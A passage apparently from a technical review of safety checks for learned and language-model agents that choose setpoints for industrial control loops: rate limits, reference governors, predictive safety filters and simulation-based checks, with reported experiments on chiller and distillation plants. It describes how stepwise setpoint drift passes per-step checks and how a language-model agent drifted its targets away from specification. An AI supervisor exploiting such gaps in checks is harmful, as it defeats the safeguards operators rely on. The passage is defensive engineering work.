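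A ratio of 4 leaves little margin if the inner loop slows down. If mineral deposits reduce the chiller's gain by a third, its loop becomes about 1.5 times slower, and the ratio falls to 2.7. A ratio of 10 would fall only to 6.7, which is why Skogestad prefers it. But a larger ratio makes the outer layers slower. With four layers, each ten times slower than the one below, a flow controller at the bottom that responds in 10 seconds means the top controller takes about 2.8 hours.

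Loops on the same level can also disturb each other. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe radiators and similar units fed by a shared water circuit. When one valve moves, the pressure changes at all the others, which move in response, and the circuit may never settle. They also cite guidance for cleanrooms against controlling both the central air handler and the zones by airflow, because the two sets of loops may counteract each other. Controlling the air handler by duct pressure and the zones by airflow makes this less likely. An agent that changes a dozen setpoints at once can set off such interactions even if each change would be harmless alone.

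Interaction between loops is more dangerous when an actuator saturates. In some plants, an actuator raises a temperature while the neighbouring loop is working and lowers it when that loop is not. Engineers detect such pairs of actuator and measurement with the relative gain array, a table that compares each actuator's effect on each measurement with the other loops on and off. A negative entry means the effect changes sign. Skogestad warns against building loops on these pairs, because they may become unstable when an actuator saturates. A setpoint that one loop cannot reach can therefore saturate its actuator and destabilise another loop whose own setpoint was reasonable.

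### Badly tuned loops and loops in manual

All the protection described so far depends on the loop working at the setpoint the agent has chosen. In Bloor and colleagues' simulated reactor, a setpoint can take the loop outside the region where it works. The reactor turns a raw material into a product, and raising the temperature increases the amount of product until a second reaction begins to consume it. Near that maximum, the effect of temperature on the product shrinks and then changes sign, so a controller with a gain that works elsewhere makes corrections in the wrong direction.

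When the product setpoint rose from 0.45 to 0.88 mol/m³, a PID controller with fixed gains became unstable. A controller with gains adjusted by a neural network also became unstable, because the network had trained only on setpoints up to 0.8. After training that included the maximum setpoint, the network reduced the gain and the loop stayed stable. The network chose gains, not setpoints, but a supervisor above the fixed-gain controller could have caused the same failure by raising the setpoint to 0.88.

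A loop in manual mode gives no protection. An operator has fixed the actuator's position, so the loop neither rejects disturbances nor responds to setpoints, and $g$ is again zero. If the agent keeps changing the setpoint while the loop is in manual, the setpoint may be far from the plant's current state when the operator switches the loop back to automatic. The agent therefore needs each loop's mode as an input. Manual control is still common in industry, according to teaching slides from NTNU, Skogestad's university in Norway.

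### What is proved for learned supervisors

The error equation for the PI loop, the limits on $Kg$ and the minimum ratio of four all assume linear behaviour. They describe a nonlinear plant only near one operating point and only while no actuator saturates. A neural network also has no single $K$, because the same change in a reading can change its output a little in one situation and a lot in another.

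Stronger results exist for a related kind of supervisor, which uses live measurements to move setpoints step by step in the direction that lowers a known cost. Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues (2019), in *Timescale Separation in Autonomous Optimization*, studied such supervisors above nonlinear plants that settle exponentially at any fixed setpoint. They proved that the combination converges if the supervisor's gain $\varepsilon$ satisfies

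$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\zeta L}.$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how quickly the plant settles, $\zeta$ how much a setpoint change disturbs it, and $L$ how strongly the supervisor reacts to a plant that has not yet settled. The same bound holds if the setpoints must stay inside a fixed range.

The bound can be far lower than stability requires. In one of the two simulated examples, instability appeared at gains above about 10 times the bound, and in the other only above 290 times. Keeping the gain within the bound in the second case would make the supervisor far slower than necessary. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021), a survey, describes tighter tests, but they apply only to linear plants and convex optimisation problems.

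Hauswirth and colleagues also give an example of a supervisor that responds abruptly. It always pushes at full strength towards the target and reverses as soon as the measurement crosses it. Because the plant lags behind, the system never settles. A learned agent that picks from a list of candidates could behave similarly when two of them have almost the same predicted cost, since a tiny change in one reading can switch its choice. A rate limit makes each jump smaller but doesn't stop the agent from switching.

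More recent work relaxes the need for a slow supervisor. Bianchi and Dörfler (2024), in *A Stability Condition for Online Feedback Optimization without Timescale Separation*, prove stability under a condition that does not depend on how fast the plant is. *Timescale Separation Through the Lens of Operator Theory* (2026) covers nonlinear plants whose low-level controller makes them contracting, so two runs with the same setpoints converge to each other wherever they start. In all these results the supervisor follows a known optimisation rule, so they do not carry over directly to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Bloor and colleagues note in their survey of reinforcement learning for process engineering that the standard formulations guarantee neither closed-loop stability nor tracking without a permanent offset. The water may therefore be exactly at its setpoint while the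 quantity the agent is meant to control, such as humidity, stays off target.

One convergence guarantee extends to neural networks in the simplest case, with one setpoint, one measurement, a constant disturbance and an inner loop that settles between decisions. If the network's steepest response multiplied by the plant's largest gain is below 1, the setpoint converges from any starting point, however irregular the network is otherwise. But a network that meets this condition can respond only weakly to its measurement. A plant with 50 measurements and 12 setpoints also needs a bound on their combined effects.

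## What do action limits and rate limits guarantee?

The PID loops hold whatever setpoint they receive, so engineers restrict what the agent may send. A program checks each requested setpoint before it reaches the loops, and corrects or discards any that breaks a limit. The check compares numbers the program already has and does not need to predict how the plant will behave.

| Limit | Example in the chilled-water plant | What it guarantees |
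|---|---|---|
| Fixed range | Supply setpoint between 5 and 11 °C | The loop never receives a value outside the range |
| Step size | Changes in multiples of 0.1 °C | No request is finer than the equipment can carry out |
| Rate limit | At most 0.5 °C per five-minute decision | The setpoint moves at most 3 °C in half an hour |
| Minimum on and off times | Each chiller switches at most once every two hours | The agent cannot wear out a chiller by rapid switching |
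| Mode-dependent limit | One range for free cooling, another for the compressors | The setpoint suits the mode that the controls report |

With this rate limit, the setpoint needs twelve decisions, or an hour, to cross its 6 °C range. A single extreme request therefore does little harm, and an operator who notices a problem after 20 minutes finds the setpoint at most 2 °C from where it started. But a setpoint that rises by 0.5 °C at every decision passes every check on its way to 11 °C. A rise of 0.1 °C per decision takes five hours to cross the range and is harder to notice.

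A rate limit also keeps an unstable agent's errors bounded, but it doesn't make the agent stable. The agent in the previous section overcorrected because its readings were one interval old ($Kg=1.6$), and without a rate limit its errors grew at each swing. If each degree of water temperature changes the air temperature by one degree, then with the limit of 0.5 °C the errors are 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and so on. They continue to oscillate between −0.5 and 0.5 °C indefinitely, repeating every 30 minutes.

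The rate limit slows good corrections as much as bad ones. If the setpoint is at 11 °C when the afternoon turns humid, the agent needs 40 minutes to bring it back to 7 °C. If one direction is safer, engineers can allow faster moves in that direction.

Minimum on and off times also make mistakes last longer. If the agent switches a chiller off at 1 p.m. and the load rises at 1:15, a two-hour minimum off time keeps the chiller off until 3 p.m. BCOOLER's developers left the number of running chillers to rules and did not let the agent choose the order in which chillers start, which the plant could change only every few weeks.

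Mode-dependent limits have a weakness when the mode changes. Luo and colleagues had BCOOLER send setpoints for both free cooling and compressor cooling at every decision, and the plant ignored those for the inactive mode. An ignored setpoint can drift anywhere in its range without visibly affecting the plant, then take effect all at once when the plant switches modes. A rate limit on the setpoint does not prevent this jump.

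Limits can also contradict each other. Suppose the setpoint is 10 °C when a humidity rule lowers the maximum to 8 °C. The rate limit allows nothing below 9.5 °C, so no value is acceptable. Conflicts like this caused some of BCOOLER's empty candidate lists, because its limits included values that facility managers had picked. The engineers found other overly strict limits by comparing BCOOLER's decisions with those of the old rules, which had sometimes used settings that BCOOLER would have chosen if its limits had allowed them.

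### Why a bounded setpoint does not bound the plant

Two setpoints can each be acceptable and still be unsafe together. The cooling that chilled water delivers, in kilowatts, is about 4.19 times its flow in litres per second times its temperature rise in degrees. Suppose that the building needs 1,500 kW, and that the water can return from the coils at no more than 14 °C without the rooms becoming too warm:

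| Supply setpoint | Flow setpoint | Greatest cooling | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 °C | 60 L/s | 1,760 kW | Yes |
| 9 °C | 80 L/s | 1,680 kW | Yes |
| 9 °C | 60 L/s | 1,260 kW | No |

Separate ranges that permit a supply temperature of 9 °C and a flow of 60 L/s also permit the two together. Changing the ranges to exclude this bad pair also excludes a good one. A joint limit avoids this by requiring that the flow times (14 − supply temperature) be at least 358. BCOOLER's constraint format allowed limits that combine several setpoints and measurements, but someone has to think of each dangerous combination beforehand.

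The plant can also become unsafe while the setpoints stay the same. If the load rises to 1,900 kW, the first pair in the table no longer delivers enough cooling, even though the agent has broken no limit. A limit can change with the conditions. For example, one of BCOOLER's temperature limits was 3 degrees above a value that moved between two levels as another measurement changed, up to a maximum. Such a limit helps only if it uses the right measurements and the program also checks the current setpoint against it.

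Disagreement between sensors causes a subtler problem. At one of BCOOLER's sites, the water had to stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C), as measured by a sensor on the main supply pipe. Each chiller controlled its output with its own sensor, which read 2 °F higher than the main one. A chiller with a setpoint of 45 °F therefore produced water that the main sensor measured at 43 °F. BCOOLER learned from the records to request 47 °F. The main sensor then read 45 °F, and the plant no longer used energy to cool the water 2 °F more than the limit required.

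A cap on the chiller setpoint limits the actual water temperature only as accurately as the sensors measure it. An engineer might reasonably have set the cap at 45 °F to match the supply limit, but that would have blocked the agent's correction. If the chiller sensors had read 2 °F low instead, the same cap would have allowed supply water at 47 °F.

The correction was right only if the main sensor was accurate. A disagreement between two sensors does not show which one is wrong, and if the main sensor was reading 2 °F low, the water was actually at 47 °F. The correction can also become outdated. Luo and colleagues show a sudden jump in the readings after someone recalibrated the chiller sensors. If a technician corrects the 2 °F error while the setpoint is at 47 °F, the chiller starts producing 47 °F water, but the agent's networks still contain the old relationship until new data change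 it.

The lower loops and the agent's training do not close these gaps. Brandner and Lucia (2025) point out in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* that PID loops can respect a constraint such as a maximum reactor temperature only indirectly, through careful tuning. They add that reinforcement learning for process control mostly turns such constraints into penalties in the reward. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note that penalties give no hard guarantee at any single decision. To limit what the plant does, the program has to predict how the plant will respond to a request.

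### Reference governors

A reference governor sits between the agent and the existing loops and moves the setpoint towards the requested value only as far as it predicts to be safe. Garone, Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky (2016), in *Reference and Command Governors for Systems with Constraints*, survey the theory, which predates its use with learned agents. If $r_t$ is the requested setpoint and $v_t$ the one that the governor applies, the update is

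$$v_t = v_{t-1} + \kappa_t\,(r_t - v_{t-1}),\qquad 0\le\kappa_t\le 1.$$

The governor chooses the largest safe $\kappa_t$. At $\kappa_t=1$ it grants the request in full, and at $\kappa_t=0$ it keeps the previous setpoint.

"Safe" has an exact definition here. Let $x$ be the present state of the plant and its loops, and let $\hat y(k\mid v,x)$ be the predicted value of the constrained measurements $k$ steps ahead if the setpoint stays at $v$. The admissible set contains every pair whose whole predicted future stays in the permitted region $Y$:

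$$O_\infty=\{(v,x): \hat y(k\mid v,x)\in Y \text{ for all } k\ge 0\}.$$

In practice, the governor also requires the final resting value to be slightly inside the limit. For a linear model under mild conditions, checking a finite number of steps is then enough to show that the limit holds at every future step.

The main guarantee is recursive feasibility, which means that the governor always has a safe choice if it starts from a safe setpoint and the model is right. Suppose that the pair $(v_t,x_t)$ is admissible, so that the whole predicted trajectory satisfies the constraints. By the next decision, the plant has moved one step along that trajectory, and the rest of it still satisfies the constraints. The governor can therefore safely keep the old setpoint, whatever the agent requests.

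Suppose that the chilled water is at rest at 8 °C, its limit is 12 °C, and the loop overshoots each setpoint change by 20%. The agent requests 11.5 °C, which is below the limit, but the water would peak at $8+1.2\times3.5=12.2$ °C. The governor needs

$$8+1.2\,(v-8)\le 12,$$

which gives $v\le 11.33$ °C and $\kappa\approx0.95$. Once the water has settled there, the remaining step of 0.17 °C would peak at only 11.53 °C, so the governor then grants the full request.

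The largest safe setpoint depends on the starting point, and is 10.83 °C if the water starts at rest at 5 °C. A fixed cap that prevents the overshoot from every starting point in the range must therefore be 10.83 °C or lower, even when a higher setpoint would be safe. A rate limit of 0.5 °C per decision would also reduce the overshoot, but the setpoint would take 35 minutes to move from 8 to 11.5 °C.

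According to earlier results that Garone and colleagues survey, the applied setpoint reaches a constant request in finite time if that request would keep the settled system strictly within its constraints. If the agent requests 13 °C, which fails this condition, the setpoint stops just short of 12 °C.

All of this depends on the model being accurate. If the true overshoot is 30%, the setpoint of 11.33 °C takes the water to 12.33 °C. If unmeasured disturbances have a known bound, the governor subtracts their worst effect from the limit. For example, if disturbances can add 0.3 °C to the water temperature, the peak has to stay below 11.7 °C and the first setpoint falls to 11.08 °C. The governor can cover bounded sensor noise in the same way, but not sensor errors larger than the assumed bound. The theory also assumes that the inner loops are already stable. *CPU- and GPU-Based Parallelization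 of the Robust Reference Governor* (2025) states this assumption and also assumes that the system's state is measured accurately.

For a nonlinear plant, engineers can treat the difference between the plant and a linear model as another bounded disturbance, but this may make the governor very conservative. They can instead estimate the current difference and assume it stays constant. Garone and colleagues report that this has worked well in some applications, but the governor then no longer guarantees recursive feasibility.

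When an agent adjusts several setpoints, the basic governor applies the same $\kappa$ to all of them, so a risky request for the supply temperature also holds back a harmless one for the pumps. A command governor searches for the admissible combination of setpoints closest to the one requested, which takes more computation. If the constraints conflict, a prioritised governor always enforces the hard ones and relaxes the others in order of importance.

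The proof also assumes that the model stays the same. An agent like BCOOLER retrains its networks every day, so a governor that used them would have a new model each day. Oveissi and Goel (2026), in *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control*, explain that the current setpoint may no longer be safe after such an update. Suppose the updated model predicts a violation at the current 11.33 °C while the agent is requesting 11.5 °C. The governor can choose only values between the two, and all of them are too warm. Oveissi and Goel's governor searches the whole permitted range, so it can lower the setpoint. If no value is safe, it picks the one with the smallest predicted violation. It enforced the constraints in three simulated systems without access to the true model, but they offer no proof of safety or stability.

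### Predictive safety filters

A reference governor assumes that the setpoint will stay constant after the present decision. A predictive safety filter plans a sequence of later moves as well. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, designed one that any reinforcement learning algorithm can use. If the agent proposes $u_L$, the filter solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\|u_L-u_0\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\; x_i\in X,\; u_i\in U,\; x_N\in S.$$

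Here $f$ is the model, $X$ and $U$ are the permitted states and actions, and $S$ is a terminal safe set, a region where a known controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. In the chilled-water plant, $S$ could be the states near rest at 7 °C. The filter applies only $u_0$, which equals the agent's proposal if a safe plan can begin with it. If the filter cannot find a new plan at the next decision, it follows the rest of the old plan and then switches to the known controller.

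Because the filter plans several moves, it can allow more requests than the governor. If changing the setpoint to 11.5 °C would cause a slow loop to take the water above 12 °C ten minutes later, the governor refuses the full change. The filter can allow it if lowering the setpoint after five minutes would still prevent the violation.

Relying on the filter is riskier if the supervisory computer fails, because the filter's plan depends on a second move that the stopped computer will never send. The local control system therefore needs a stored copy of the plan. A governor avoids this problem because it has already checked that the last setpoint can be held safely, which is what many plants do when the supervisor stops.

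Wabersich and Zeilinger define a plant as safe if it respects all its constraints at all times with a chosen probability. To allow for uncertainty, the filter adds a margin around each planned trajectory, which widens further into the future. The model must still describe that uncertainty correctly. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that even minor deviations from the model's assumptions can make the filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem that always has a solution and steers the plant back to states where the original filter works. They demonstrate this method in numerical examples.

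Recent work has put such filters under learning agents whose models are neural networks. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble of networks, as BCOOLER does. BCOOLER widens its safety margin when the networks disagree, whereas this filter rejects any plan that passes through situations where the disagreement is too large compared with the plant's ordinary noise. Without this rule, an optimiser tends to find plans that look safe only because the model is wrong.

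The proof that the margins cover everything the plant can do assumes, among other things, that the networks have negligible bias and do not underestimate the noise wherever they agree. All 100,000 runs of a simulated cart with a balancing pole stayed within the predicted margins. The tests with a learning agent used a simpler calculation that lacks the formal guarantees. The filter still led to fewer violations than an earlier neural-network filter on a pendulum, the cart and a drone, and the agent performed about as well as it did without a filter. The optimisation was slow, which matters for a drone but perhaps less for a chiller plant whose setpoints are chosen every five minutes.

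In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) present a safety filter that doesn't need an explicit plant model. They use reinforcement learning to set the parameters of a small optimisation problem, which is structured so that the filter can be formally certified to remain safe over time. In their numerical tests, the filter intervened less than conventional filters and was safer.

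Few of these filters act on the setpoints of existing loops. The filter in *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) comes close, though its low-level controller is itself a learned agent. It predicts the combined behaviour of the machine and that controller, and adds a conservative margin for the model's error. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (2026) describes a simpler filter for a heat-pump valve, which enforces an energy budget by comparing the energy left in the budget with the time left, and tightens its tolerance towards the end of the period. Enforcing a budget requires much less prediction than enforcing a temperature limit, because the energy already used is known.

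Other designs accept or reject a proposed action instead of finding the smallest change that would make it acceptable. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) describes a design that applies a learned action only if it meets stability and safety conditions, and otherwise uses MPC or a stabilising controller. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) applies a safety gate to an agent that supervises control in a distillation benchmark.

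A filter also changes what the agent learns. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines a perfect filter as one that intervenes only if an action would immediately take the plant out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe. The agent then trains as if the filter were part of the plant. An agent like BCOOLER, which learns the effect of each setpoint from records, needs those records to include the setpoint that the filter applied. If they show only the agent's request for 11.5 °C when the filter applied 11.33 °C, the agent will attribute the results to the wrong setpoint.

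### Learned action correction

Another approach replaces the explicit safety check with a learned estimate of how bad each action is. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (Durkin, Stolte and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach on a simulated polymer reactor. Every half hour, the agent changes the feed of the chemical that starts the reaction and the temperature of the cooling jacket. The agent learned from simulated runs under PI controllers with varied tuning, without experimenting on the reactor. The task is dangerous because the reaction runs away at about 365 K, only 10 K above one of the target temperatures.

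A second neural network estimates the cost $\hat c(s,a)$ of action $a$ in state $s$. The program then shifts each proposed action in the direction that lowers this estimate:

$$a' = a-\eta\,\nabla_a\hat c(s,a).$$

The network's structure makes the cost convex in the action, so the correction cannot get stuck in a false minimum. However, if the step size $\eta$ is too large, the correction can overshoot the minimum and raise the cost. Convexity also made the estimates less accurate. In one of the three test scenarios, the convex network's mean error was 2.20, compared with 0.47 for an ordinary network of the same size.

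In the simulations, the corrected agents could outperform the PI controllers and stayed stable in every scenario. But the correction does not guarantee that the reactor stays within a temperature limit. The objective to be minimized in these tests was the sum of the deviations from the polymer and temperature targets, so an action could lower the objective's estimated value and still bring the reactor closer to 365 K. The correction also adjusts every action, including safe ones, whereas a predictive filter leaves an action unchanged if it can find a safe plan that starts with that action. A plant could run a governor or filter after the correction, then limit the result to a fixed range, so that the last check does not depend on a model.

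## Does simulating each setpoint first catch the bad ones?

A reference governor works best with a model simple enough for proofs. Many plants also have a detailed simulation, which allows a more direct check. A program copies the plant's current state into the simulation, applies the proposed setpoint and simulates the next half hour, say. It passes the setpoint on only if the simulated plant stays within its limits. Engineers call a simulation that tracks a particular plant this way a digital twin.

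*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, published in July 2026 by the independent researcher Christian Rosenthal, reports a detailed experiment on such a check. The plant was also simulated.

### The column, the agent and the check

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it, so the lighter component collects at the top and the heavier one at the bottom. Rosenthal used a standard simulated column with 40 stages. The top product must contain 99% of the lighter component and the bottom product 1%. The controllers adjust how much condensed liquid flows back into the top and how much vapour rises from the bottom, and each flow affects both products. Turning on one purity loop reduces the effect of the other loop's actuator on its own product to about a thirty-sixth of what it was.

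Rosenthal compared four arrangements, with the same loops holding the liquid levels in each:

1. PID loops hold both purities at fixed setpoints.
2. A linear MPC controller replaces these PID loops and holds the same fixed setpoints.
3. An agent chooses new purity setpoints for the MPC controller every five minutes.
4. The agent chooses setpoints for the MPC controller, and a simulation checks each pair before it takes effect.

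The agent is the large language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. At each decision, a program writes the column's measurements into a prompt, and the model returns two target purities and a reason for them. Simple rules reject obvious errors, such as a top target below the bottom one, and the model has two chances to revise its answer.

This agent was not trained on the column by reinforcement learning, so its skill at choosing purities is a poor guide to a trained agent's. But the check receives only two numbers, and its result would be the same if a trained network had sent them, so its weaknesses matter for any learned supervisor. A trained agent needs an outside check just as much. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists no built-in guarantees for reinforcement learning that works without a model of the plant.

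For each proposal, the program copies the state of the column and simulates the next 30 minutes, the length of six decisions. During this run, the setpoints stay at the proposed values, the MPC controller keeps working, and the feed stays as it is. The program then tests nine constraints on the purity of both products, the liquid levels, the compositions and flows, and the actuators. If the copy breaks any of them or the simulation fails to run, the program applies the last accepted pair of setpoints instead. It also records which constraint was broken and by how much.

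### What the agent adds without a check

Rosenthal first compared the unchecked agent with MPC at 16 combinations of feed flow and feed composition away from the normal operating point. In one test, the column had to reach its specification with the actuators starting at their normal positions, which did not suit the new feed. The agent's 95th-percentile error, measured as deviation from the specification added up over an hour, was about 0.36 times that of MPC. MPC's linear model fits the column poorly in these conditions, and no single tuning Rosenthal tried worked well both near the normal operating point and far from it. The agent could respond by moving the targets.

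The ratio may overstate this advantage, because about 416 of the agent's 800 runs in this test failed and the percentile apparently covers only the runs that finished. A nonlinear MPC controller might have matched the agent, but Rosenthal did not test one.

In the other test, the column started at its specification and the feed then changed. The agent's 95th-percentile error was 3.90, about ten times MPC's 0.38. The setpoints were already right, so the agent had little to gain by moving them. With another language model, Nemotron-3-Super, the error was 1.7 to 2 times MPC's, so the disadvantage depends heavily on the agent. Nemotron-3-Super completed only 33 of its 800 runs in the first test.

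Rosenthal also placed the agent directly above the PID loops, without MPC or the simulation check, at the normal operating point. The table gives the error for each disturbance, with medians of ten runs for the agent:

| Change in the feed | PID, fixed setpoints | MPC, fixed setpoints | Agent above MPC | Agent above PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow +20% | 0.331 | 0.013 | 0.133 | 1.020 |
| Flow −20% | 0.304 | 0.021 | 0.198 | 0.549 |
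| Lighter component +10% | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.139 |
| Lighter component −10% | 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.147 |

When the agent adjusted the setpoints of the PID loops, the error was 1.8 to 8.2 times as large as with fixed setpoints. All the runs finished, so an operator checking only for breakdowns would have missed the problem. When the agent adjusted the setpoints for MPC, it improved on fixed setpoints for one of the four disturbances.

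### Slow drift

The agent's worst failures came when the feed flow was already high and then rose by another 20%. In six of ten unchecked runs at one operating point, the agent treated the column's disturbed state as a new specification. As the bottom product became less pure, the agent moved the target to match, the MPC followed the target, and the purity fell further. In one run, the bottom product was heading toward 69% lighter component instead of 1%.

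The check greatly reduced the error at both operating points. At this one, the 95th-percentile error fell from 11.5 to 0.77, equivalent to a drop in average deviation over the hour from 19 percentage points to about 1.3. The median error fell from 6.4 to 0.49. At the second operating point, the agent drifted in five of ten unchecked runs, and the check cut the 95th-percentile error from 9.5 to 0.60.

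But the check accepted the early steps of the drift, with all nine constraints satisfied. It tests one proposal at a time, as if the setpoints would then stay at the proposed values. Each early step would have been safe if the drift had stopped there, but the steps that followed made it dangerous.

The same can happen in the chilled-water plant. Suppose the supply water must stay below 12 °C, and the agent raises the setpoint from 7 °C by 0.5 °C at every decision. If the loop doesn't overshoot, the check accepts every request up to 11.5 °C. It blocks the request for 12 °C and substitutes the last accepted setpoint, which is now 11.5 °C. A longer simulation would not catch the drift earlier, because the water would stay at 11.5 °C if the agent stopped there.

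The program could catch the drift earlier by limiting the setpoint's total distance from the incumbent controller's choice. It could also simulate the agent's later decisions instead of holding the setpoint constant. Simulating those decisions takes little extra computation if the agent is a small neural network, but a language model would need five more calls for each simulated half hour.

The substitute setpoints also left the column off its specification. It did not return to within 0.1 percentage points by the end of the hour in any of the runs that Rosenthal examined. In a first set of runs, seven of the 48 agent proposals that the check rejected at the two drifting operating points were attempts to return to the specification. The simulation predicted an impossible negative flow during the jump back, so the program kept the drifted setpoints. A reference governor could have allowed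 part of the move. In a second set of runs, none of the 47 rejections at these points blocked a recovery, so this failure may be uncommon.

Preventing the drift with a clearer prompt worked better than containing it with the simulation check. Rosenthal's original prompt asked the agent to minimise the error without making clear that this meant holding the specification. Adding one instruction to clarify this eliminated the drift in ten runs at each of the two operating points. With the added instruction and no check, the median errors were 0.13 and 0.10, compared with 0.49 and 0.51 with the original prompt and the check. The equivalent for a reinforcement learning agent would be a reward that directly penalises distance from the specification.

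### A specification on the limit

In the second set, Rosenthal ran the checked agent 200 times, at four operating points with five scenarios each. The scenarios were the four feed changes in the table and one hour without a disturbance. The program checked 1,839 proposals and rejected 590, 534 of them because of one limit.

The top product's purity specification was 99%, which was also the check's upper limit. After most of the disturbances, the MPC controller settled 0.004 to 0.063 percentage points above that, and the check counted the slightly purer product as a violation. Rosenthal had added a tolerance because rounding errors alone were triggering rejections, but it was only 0.0001 percentage points.

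The 590 interventions had three kinds of result:

- In 318 cases, the program replaced a proposal that differed from the specification. Rosenthal classes these as effective and says that the substitute was the specification itself, but in the drifting runs it must have been a setpoint that had already drifted.
- In 221 cases, the intervention had no effect. The agent proposed the specification, the check rejected it, and the last accepted setpoints were also the specification. The program therefore applied the same setpoints that had just failed its simulation.
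- In 51 cases, the run ended because the check rejected the agent's first proposal and there were no earlier setpoints to fall back on.

Fifty of the 51 ended runs were at one operating point with a low feed flow. The agent had behaved well there without the check, and its first proposal matched the specification exactly. But the simulated purity rose 0.048 percentage points above the limit within six seconds, before any disturbance began, so the check made this operating point unusable. The other run ended at a steady operating point, where the agent first proposed 98% and 2% and the simulated bottom product crossed its limit of 3%. A plant therefore needs a safe fallback in place before the agent makes its first decision.

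In three of the five scenarios at the normal operating point, the check rejected 110 of 120 proposals, although Rosenthal had predicted that it would not intervene there. The column ran at its specification whatever the agent proposed. The error was the same as without the check or lower. When the feed flow fell by 20%, for example, the error was 0.061 with the check and 0.198 without it. The check helped here by keeping the agent from choosing the setpoints, which a plant could do more simply by leaving them fixed.

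Rosenthal's main proposed remedy, still untested, is to keep the specification slightly inside the limit. A top purity of 98.9% would leave 0.1 percentage points of room, more than the largest deviation in these runs. A real plant would need more room for sensor noise and errors in the simulation.

The problem will probably occur in cooling plants too, because an agent that saves energy pushes the plant towards its limits, as BCOOLER did with its 45 °F maximum for the supply water. Like BCOOLER's automatic handover, a simulation check needs to tolerate small violations, and the tolerance should be based on how closely the loops normally hold their setpoints.

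### When the simulation is wrong

In Rosenthal's experiment, the column and its copy used the same equations and started from the same state. The check therefore modeled the plant perfectly except for future changes in the feed, but it still accepted the drift and blocked a harmless specification. These failures came from the design of the check, so a more accurate simulation would not remove them.

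Rosenthal reports a detection rate of 100%, but explains that this is true by definition, because the same simulation both checks the proposed setpoints and determines which ones count as unsafe. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often a check with an imperfect model would miss a dangerous setpoint. Rosenthal also tested only one column.

One way to allow for model error is to measure it on the real machine. In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), researchers flew a small drone and compared each measured state with the one their model had predicted a step earlier. They used the largest difference as the error bound for their safety filter. Engineers could do the same with a chiller plant's records, but the bound would cover only conditions like those in the records.

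Even an accurate simulation can miss a slow violation because it stops after a fixed time. Suppose the chilled water is at 10 °C, its limit is 12 °C, and a setpoint would warm it by 0.05 °C per minute. The water would reach the limit after 40 minutes, but a 30-minute simulation ends at 11.5 °C, so the check accepts the setpoint. Fifteen minutes later, the simulation predicts the violation and the check rejects the setpoint. It then substitutes the last accepted setpoint, which is the same one, so the water keeps warming. A predictive safety filter avoids this because it only accepts plans that end in a region where a known controller can keep the plant safe.

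### Tests on other plants

Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, compared a simulation check with other kinds of check on a simulated plant that makes acetone. The plant has eight PI loops and eleven safety interlocks. When equipment fails, a language-model agent can change the loops' setpoints, adjust the feed rate, start a standby pump or operate auxiliary equipment. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of 20 fault scenarios. The table shows the number of stops with an agent:

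| Language model | Format and range check only | Review by the same model | 30-minute simulation | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, decisions after new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, decisions after new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, decisions after new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, decisions after new events | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

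The simulation made a clear difference only for the agent that could act every five minutes while a fault lasted. This agent had more chances to do harm, which may explain the result, but the fault diagnosis method also differed. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so differences of one or two stops could be due to chance.

In one scenario, the simulation check avoided a bad setpoint that a range limit allowed. The drum that collects the condensed top product was leaking. The agent without a simulation check lowered the setpoint for the drum's level, so the level controller drew off even more liquid. The plant stopped at about minute 23, compared with minute 46 without an agent. With the check, the agent instead reduced the feed and raised a temperature setpoint at the top of the column, which kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

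A check can't supply a good action if the agent never proposes one. In four scenarios where a single pump failed, Llama 3.2 3B did nothing when it had only the format and range check. With rules that required it to cite measurements as evidence, stay within its authority and follow operating procedures, it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. These rules don't predict how the plant will respond, but Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that having to fill in the record they require may have guided the model towards a useful action. *ADMITBench* (2026), which evaluates industrial recommendations with similar rules, warns that its framework is not a safety certificate.

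The simulation check in *OperAItor* also differs from Rosenthal's when no proposal fully solves the problem. It compares each proposal with doing nothing and applies the best one if that is an improvement. Suppose a chiller is failing, the limit is 12 °C, and the water will reach 13 °C at the present setpoint but only 12.3 °C if the agent reduces the flow. The check in *OperAItor* would allow the reduction, but Rosenthal's would reject it and let the water reach 13 °C.

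*OperAItor* returns rejected proposals to the agent with feedback, as did an earlier system, *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025). When GPT-5 nano made repeated decisions, the simulation check accepted the model's first proposal as a full recovery only 3% of the time, so the plant depended mostly on revised proposals and partial remedies.

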